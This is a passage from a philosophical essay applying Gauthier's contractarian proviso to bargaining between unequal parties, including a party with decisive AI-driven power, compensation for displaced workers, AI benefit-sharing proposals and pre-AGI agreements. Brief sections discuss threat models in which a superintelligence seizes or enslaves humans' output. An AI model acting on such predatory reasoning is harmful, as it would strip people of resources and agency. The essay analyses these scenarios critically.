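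Gauthier is open to the same objection, because he too measures Eve's enclosure against common use. He ensures that the others share in the improvement, but his theory includes legitimate holdings in the baseline, so the first family's lead carries into later bargains. If the two families produce a surplus of 20 and divide it equally, they end up with 28 and 22. Neither has threatened or raided the other, and the whole difference comes from who enclosed the land first. A defender could say that being first is no injustice. That may be right when each family had the same chance, but it is harder to defend to a family that arrived a generation later.

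### Big, Little and the limit of scope

The proviso rests on the hope of gaining from later cooperation, so it does not bind a party that expects no such gain. Carlsmith shows how much this permits in a second case about Big and Little. Each man can produce one happy day for himself or two for the other. If each works for the other, both get two happy days instead of one. But Big can also burn Little alive, which would give Big three.

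If the proviso applied, it would clearly forbid Big from burning Little. Big would have 1 day in Little's absence and gets 3 by burning him, while Little loses everything. But Big expects only 2 days from fair cooperation, so he has no reason to accept the proviso. Little can't offer him a better deal either. If Little worked only for Big, and Big used his own effort for himself, Big would have 2 + 1 = 3 days, the same as he gets by burning Little, and Little would have none. Any terms that left Little with something would give Big less than that.

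Carlsmith then makes Little less useful. If Little can offer only 1.1 days, Big will burn him for 1.2. If Little can offer nothing, Big may do whatever he likes to him, even if he gains very little by it. In general, a self-interested Big has reason to spare Little only if

Big's gain from fair cooperation ≥ Big's gain from predation

This comparison leaves out Little's suffering. It also leaves out animals and people not yet born, because they can't return a favour.

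Being useful may not be enough to protect the weak. Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements relies on other people's ability to spot a cheat. Carlsmith points out that the same person might therefore have a moral claim against a clumsy con artist but none against a skilled one.

### Can self-interest reach further?

Eggers argues in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism* that Gauthier and other leading contractarians accept consequences of this kind, at least implicitly, because they are committed to a narrow idea of self-interest. A wider idea would protect more people. Most adults care about someone who can't repay them, and a parent whose work others need could refuse to join any agreement that leaves out her disabled child. This protects the child only as long as the parent cares about the child and others need the parent's work. Little has no such protector. Gauthier also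 can't easily use this reply, because he answered the case of the two farmers by setting aside people's concern for one another.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier suggests that people who cooperate on fair terms will come to care about one another, especially in activities they could not enjoy alone, such as playing in an orchestra. This is psychologically plausible, but it starts with people who already have something to offer each other.

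A more promising reply is that the strong may not stay strong. Everyone was once an infant, and most people will be ill or frail at some point. A healthy adult therefore has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, much as she has a reason to buy insurance. She might prefer a rule that covers everyone, because checking who had contributed enough would be expensive and she might fail the check herself.

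How far this answers Kymlicka depends on which claim he needs to establish. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the claim that such a theory can't protect vulnerable people from the claim that it protects them only in the right circumstances. One possible case of protection is enough to refute the first claim, and the paper credits Peter Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* with providing one. The paper concedes that these theories can't answer the second claim by guaranteeing protection. The insurance argument has the same limit, since it gives no reason for restraint to a party confident that it will never need help.

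### Gauthier's ideal agents

In 2016 Gauthier instead had an ideal agent represent each person, with the agents negotiating on equal terms. Little then has someone to speak for him whether or not Big finds him useful. Little's agent would not agree to the fire, and the two agents would presumably settle on 2 days each.

If the agents are equal only in skill, they protect clients who haggle badly or are desperate for a deal, but they still bargain from their clients' baselines. In the earlier illustration, where seizure leaves the strong party with 50 and the weak party with 10, they would still agree on 70/30. To reach 50/50, they must also disregard what the strong party could seize. To protect Little, they must disregard that Big would do better without any agreement.

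At this point Gauthier's device starts to resemble Rawls's original position, in which the people choosing the rules don't know their own talents or social position. As Stark explains, this means that people's abilities no longer affect whether it is rational for them to agree. People can't refuse terms on the grounds of being strong if they don't know whether they are. Rawls can justify this restriction because he assumes from the start that people have equal moral standing. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and he set out to derive morality without assuming equal moral standing.

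Gauthier might say that Big should keep the agreement because Big's ideal agent would have made it. An example from Carlsmith makes this hard to accept. Suppose an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to acquire, for four hours, a disposition to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You refuse. Later that evening, your roommate shouts "Eureka!" It would have been rational to take the offer, but that gives you no reason to tear out your hair now. Big likewise never made the bargain or appointed the agents who did, so Gauthier needs some further reason why Big should keep it.

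Self-interest can sometimes give people a reason to accept the terms that equal agents would choose. People who depend on each other about equally save time and avoid fights by going straight to those terms, and each would lose more by holding out than they could expect to win. This reason weakens as one side needs the other less, and Big has no such reason at all, because he would lose a day under equal terms. Gauthier could also build the equality into his account of rationality, but that would face Uzan-Milofsky's objection that he assumes what he needs to prove. He can justify ideal agents for everyone if he adds a premise that each person's interests count, whether or not anyone gains by respecting them. Without that premise, his argument justifies an agent for Little only when Big needs Little's cooperation.

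## What would the proviso require of a party with decisive technological power?

Gauthier did not write about AI. Except where a source is named, this section extends his theory to a case he never discussed, in which one party gains decisive technological power, a lead large enough to impose its terms on all others.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want, have mostly used Gauthier in passing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI with principles that people could agree on despite their different values, and cites Gauthier for the idea that such an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits relative to a fair initial bargaining position. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, includes a definition of "Gauthierian contractarianism" in which bargainers start from positions "they attained without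 disadvantaging others". This is stricter than Gauthier's own rule, which allows the upstream polluter to disadvantage his neighbour. The difference matters when one party's AI puts other people out of work.

Suppose A and B each have 40. AI then raises A to 1,000 and leaves B at 40. The two could produce only 2 more by cooperating, because A's machines can do nearly everything B can. The Intelligence Curse makes the same point about whole societies, arguing that people have bargaining power because governments and companies need them.

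If A and B bargain from the proviso baseline of 1,000 and 40, each gets half the surplus of 2, and they end with 1,001 and 41. If A first seizes B's 40 at no cost, they bargain from 1,040 and 0 and end with 1,041 and 1. The proviso therefore protects B from losing almost everything, but B still gets 1 of the 962 that A and B have gained together.

B may even end up worse off than before. If cooperation used to add 20, B had 50 before A's machines replaced B's work, and now has 41. A has done nothing wrong by the absence test, because B would have only 40 without A. A rule that protected the 50 would oblige A to keep paying for work it no longer needs.

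The surplus could also be much larger than 2. Windfall Trust lists lower prices as one way AI might benefit poorer countries, and A's inventions might be worth a great deal to B while costing A little to supply. If cooperation added 200, B would end up with 140. B's prospects under the proviso depend almost entirely on the size of the surplus, and hardly at all on A's wealth.

### How A got to 1,000

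If A built its AI entirely from its own work and resources, it owes B nothing under the proviso, like one of Gauthier's Robinson Crusoes who has an unusually good island. The proviso also forbids B to take 100 from A, because B would then gain by making A worse off than A would be alone.

A might instead have trained its AI on B's writing, without which it could have reached only 400. B still has its writing after A copies it. If B loses nothing from the copying, A has not worsened B's situation and owes nothing, even though A gains 600. If the copying costs B 5 in lost sales, full compensation is 5.

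B would do far better if A needed its consent. The baselines would then be 400 for A and 40 for B, and the surplus would be 602, so A would end with 701 and B with 341. Gauthier gives people an exclusive right to their own powers, so B can refuse to write anything new for A. For work it has already finished, B can claim only compensation, unless Gauthier's argument for exclusive ownership succeeds, and Torek gives good reasons to doubt that it does. A writer is therefore in a much stronger position before the training than after it. Even before the training, A could probably do without any one writer, so writers would have to refuse together.

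Coercion is the easiest case to judge. If A takes B's 40 by force, A has to give it back. If A got from 400 to 1,000 by forcing B to work, the proviso excludes the extra 600 from A's baseline, and B again ends with 341. But Gauthier's case for accepting this result is weaker here. He thought former victims could ignore the threat of renewed predation because fighting brings losses, whereas A can seize what it wants without losses.

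### When does A owe for B's lost livelihood?

Suppose A uses no force and none of B's work, but uses its AI to take B's customers, and B falls from 40 to 15. B is worse off than it would be without A. But A would have sold just as much if B had never existed, so it gains nothing through B. By the absence test alone, A is in the same position as the polluter and does not owe B the 25 it lost.

The debt arises once A and B expect to cooperate, because Gauthier then requires people to compensate others fully for the costs they impose. If A pays the 25, the baselines become 975 and 40, and the parties end with 976 and 41. But A could have kept 1,000 by having nothing to do with B. Since A gets half the surplus, paying the debt is worthwhile for A only if cooperation adds more than 50. A therefore has less reason to accept the debt when it needs B less.

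Lost customers also probably don't count as an imposed cost. When a good baker takes customers from a bad one, few people think she should compensate him. B has a right to use its own powers, but no right to have others buy what it makes. B's claim is stronger if A damages something B depends on, for instance by drawing so much water for its data centres that B can't farm.

Even where A would otherwise owe the 25, it might answer that a rival would have built the same AI anyway. Taken literally, the absence test allows this excuse, because B would still have only 15 without A, so A has not made B worse off. The cruel slave owner could similarly argue that, without him, his slaves would have belonged to his crueller neighbour.

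The remedy is again to imagine both A and the rival absent. B would then have 40, so A still owes the debt. Even for someone who accepts the excuse, it covers only the period after the rival would have caught up. If B loses 25 a year and the rival was two years behind, A still owes 50.

### The unemployed and the surfer

In 2016 Gauthier argued that people who are involuntarily unemployed may have a claim to compensation, up to a limit, while someone who chooses to surf instead of working does not. This gives B a better argument than the loss of customers does. If B wants to work and can now earn only 15, it may have a claim to some or all of the 25. If B could earn 30 by retraining but chooses not to, its claim shrinks to 10.

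Much depends on the limit on what a party can be asked to pay. One natural limit is B's loss, which is 25. Another is the payer's gain from cooperating, since anyone asked for more would do better to leave. A's gain is 1.

AI may also make Gauthier's distinction hard to apply. An official can test whether someone is voluntarily unemployed by offering them a job. If machines do all the work for less than a person needs to live on, there is no job to offer, and the official cannot tell the surfer, who would refuse one, from people who would accept.

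The Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal from the Future of Humanity Institute, comes close to Gauthier's distinction. Under it, companies would bind themselves in advance to donate part of their profits if AI brought them unprecedented income, such as 1% of the world's economic output. The money could compensate people whom technology had left "faultlessly unemployed".

### Do current proposals compensate people or share the gains?

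On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the US Senate that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to Fortune (2026), the bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. At current valuations the fund would hold about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

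The argument for the bill is partly about compensation. Sanders says AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have created, and Hale's *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (2026) takes its title from a stronger line of his. But the payments don't depend on what anyone has lost, so in Gauthier's terms the bill shares a surplus. An illustrator who has lost her living to AI would get the same cheque as a surgeon who has lost nothing, and an illustrator in Brazil would get no cheque, though her work is part of humanity's knowledge too.

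Half is also a large share by Gauthier's rule. The public would get that much only if the companies could have gained nothing from AI without its consent. A and B would then both start from 40 and end with 521 each. If the companies could have made most of the gains alone, the proviso would count much of the tax as taking advantage of them. Sanders could reply that no AI company could have gained much without public courts, roads and customers, which is plausible, but applying Gauthier's rule would still require an estimate of how much each could have gained.

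OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers milder ideas as a starting point for discussion. One, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, is a Public Wealth Fund that could pay its returns directly to citizens. This too shares a surplus, and OpenAI leaves open who would fund it.

National funds do little for people in other countries. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes an international scheme to redistribute economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. The redistribution is mostly surplus sharing, since it aims to distribute AI's gains fairly whether or not AI has harmed the receiving countries. Transferring technology could do more for a poor country in the long run, because it raises the country's baseline. If it raised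 B's baseline from 40 to 200, B would start every later bargain from 200.

The limits on dangerous capabilities might create a claim to compensation. Suppose B could have reached 100 by developing a technology that richer countries persuade it to give up. They have then left B 60 worse off, and they should compensate it for that loss if they want its cooperation. B would have no such claim for giving up a weapon it meant to use for extortion.

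GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also considers a multilateral fund and pledges by companies to give away profits above a threshold. According to the Environmental Change Institute, Francesco Fuso Nerini likewise suggests voluntary contributions, because national borders limit windfall taxes. Voluntary payments are easier to arrange, but they let a company treat money it owes as a gift.

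### Would A comply?

A gets 1,001 by respecting the proviso and 1,041 by seizing B's property first. If it cares only about its own payoff, it has no reason not to seize the property. Drawing on cases like this, Carlsmith warns that trying to rebuild familiar morality out of game theory can mislead people about how very capable AI systems will behave. Such systems might be to humans as Big is to Little, and he sees no good reason to expect them to become cooperative liberals just because they are clever.

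Thompson (2025) takes a more hopeful view in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He models a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that cares nothing for people but wants something they produce, such as zinc. If people can credibly punish theft, it trades with them. He then considers three harder cases in which people cannot do this.

In one, the machine has rivals and people can move to them, so it takes only part of their output to keep them from leaving. In another, people have nowhere to go, but the machine still takes only part, because they would produce less if it took everything. In both cases it holds back if

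δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what A gets by taking everything now, s is what A can take in each later period after doing so, and T is what A gets in every period if it holds back. The discount factor δ is how much A values a unit in the next period compared with a unit now. Suppose B produces 40 a year. A can take all 40 now and only 4 a year afterwards, or it can take 20 every year. A will hold back if δ is at least 20/36, or about 0.56. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to hold back, because it has no natural lifespan.

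This is much better for B than total seizure, but it falls well short of what the proviso requires. A takes 20 a year and gives nothing in return. A never trades in either case, because taking part of the output always leaves it better off than buying it would. The result looks more like Buchanan's natural distribution.

In the remaining case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. It can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, and people produce just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance, which it does if it is patient enough. Thompson ranks this as the worst of the three cases for humans, which is odd, because it is the only one in which they get paid. Their power to withhold future work protects them, as it protected the writer before the training. This protection fails if the machine can force people to produce or can take back its payment. Thompson treats enslavement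 as a version of the case without an exit, in which a patient owner would keep his slaves healthy and educated if that raised their output.

All three cases assume that the machine wants what humans make. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that even a machine that is better at everything may leave dull work to humans so that it can do what only it can do. That gives the machine a reason for some trade, but not a reason to leave people the land and energy they live on if it could produce more with them than people do. If the machine wants nothing from humans, he suggests that they could pay it to limit the damage it causes. B has at most 40 to offer, and under Gauthier's rule for people who cooperate, the machine would pay the humans instead.

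### A deal before anyone has won

A party that doesn't yet know whether it will be A or B has a better reason to share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race between the United States and China for a decisive advantage, each with a 50% chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

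If both sides cared only about the average number of units, they would have no reason to agree, because the race is worth 5,000.5 units to each of them. But if each cares about orders of magnitude, going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, winning 10,000 units is worth 4 and being left with 1 unit is worth 0, so the race is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A guaranteed 5,000 is fifty times that amount. The two sides together would need only a little over 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves about 9,800 to share.

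That surplus shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. It is 6,016 if one side has a 90% chance of winning and 879 if it has a 99% chance. Waiting therefore reduces the surplus on average. If both sides expect news that will raise one side's chance from 50% to 90%, waiting for it will lose them more than a third of the surplus, whichever side it favours.

The baseline for this deal is what each side can expect from the race, which is a gamble on something like the natural distribution. The side more likely to win therefore gets better terms. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it won't accept less than about 3,981 units, while the other would settle for 3. Applying Gauthier's division rule from those minimums gives the favourite roughly 8,500 units and the other side roughly 1,500.

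The proviso's requirements are less clear. If it only required each side to leave the other what it has now (10 units in this example), the two would start from equal positions and split the resources equally, whatever their odds of winning. But the absence test might permit a much worse outcome for the loser. If either power would have taken all 10,000 units had it been alone, the winner has gained nothing through the loser and may keep everything, just as Big may keep all the fruit. A cautious power might well prefer Forethought's deal to the proviso.

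Keeping the agreement is the hard part. Once one side is confident of winning, it has a strong reason to break its word, and sanctions are unlikely to deter a power that is about to control nearly everything. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems of this kind are especially likely between AI systems and humans. Gauthier would want both powers to be constrained maximizers, but that helps only if each can tell whether the other is one, and a government can hide a research programme. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, or jointly build AI systems with enough force to enforce the agreement. It is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

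In such a deal, the two powers each give up a chance at everything in return for a guaranteed share, so countries with no chance of winning the race have nothing to offer.
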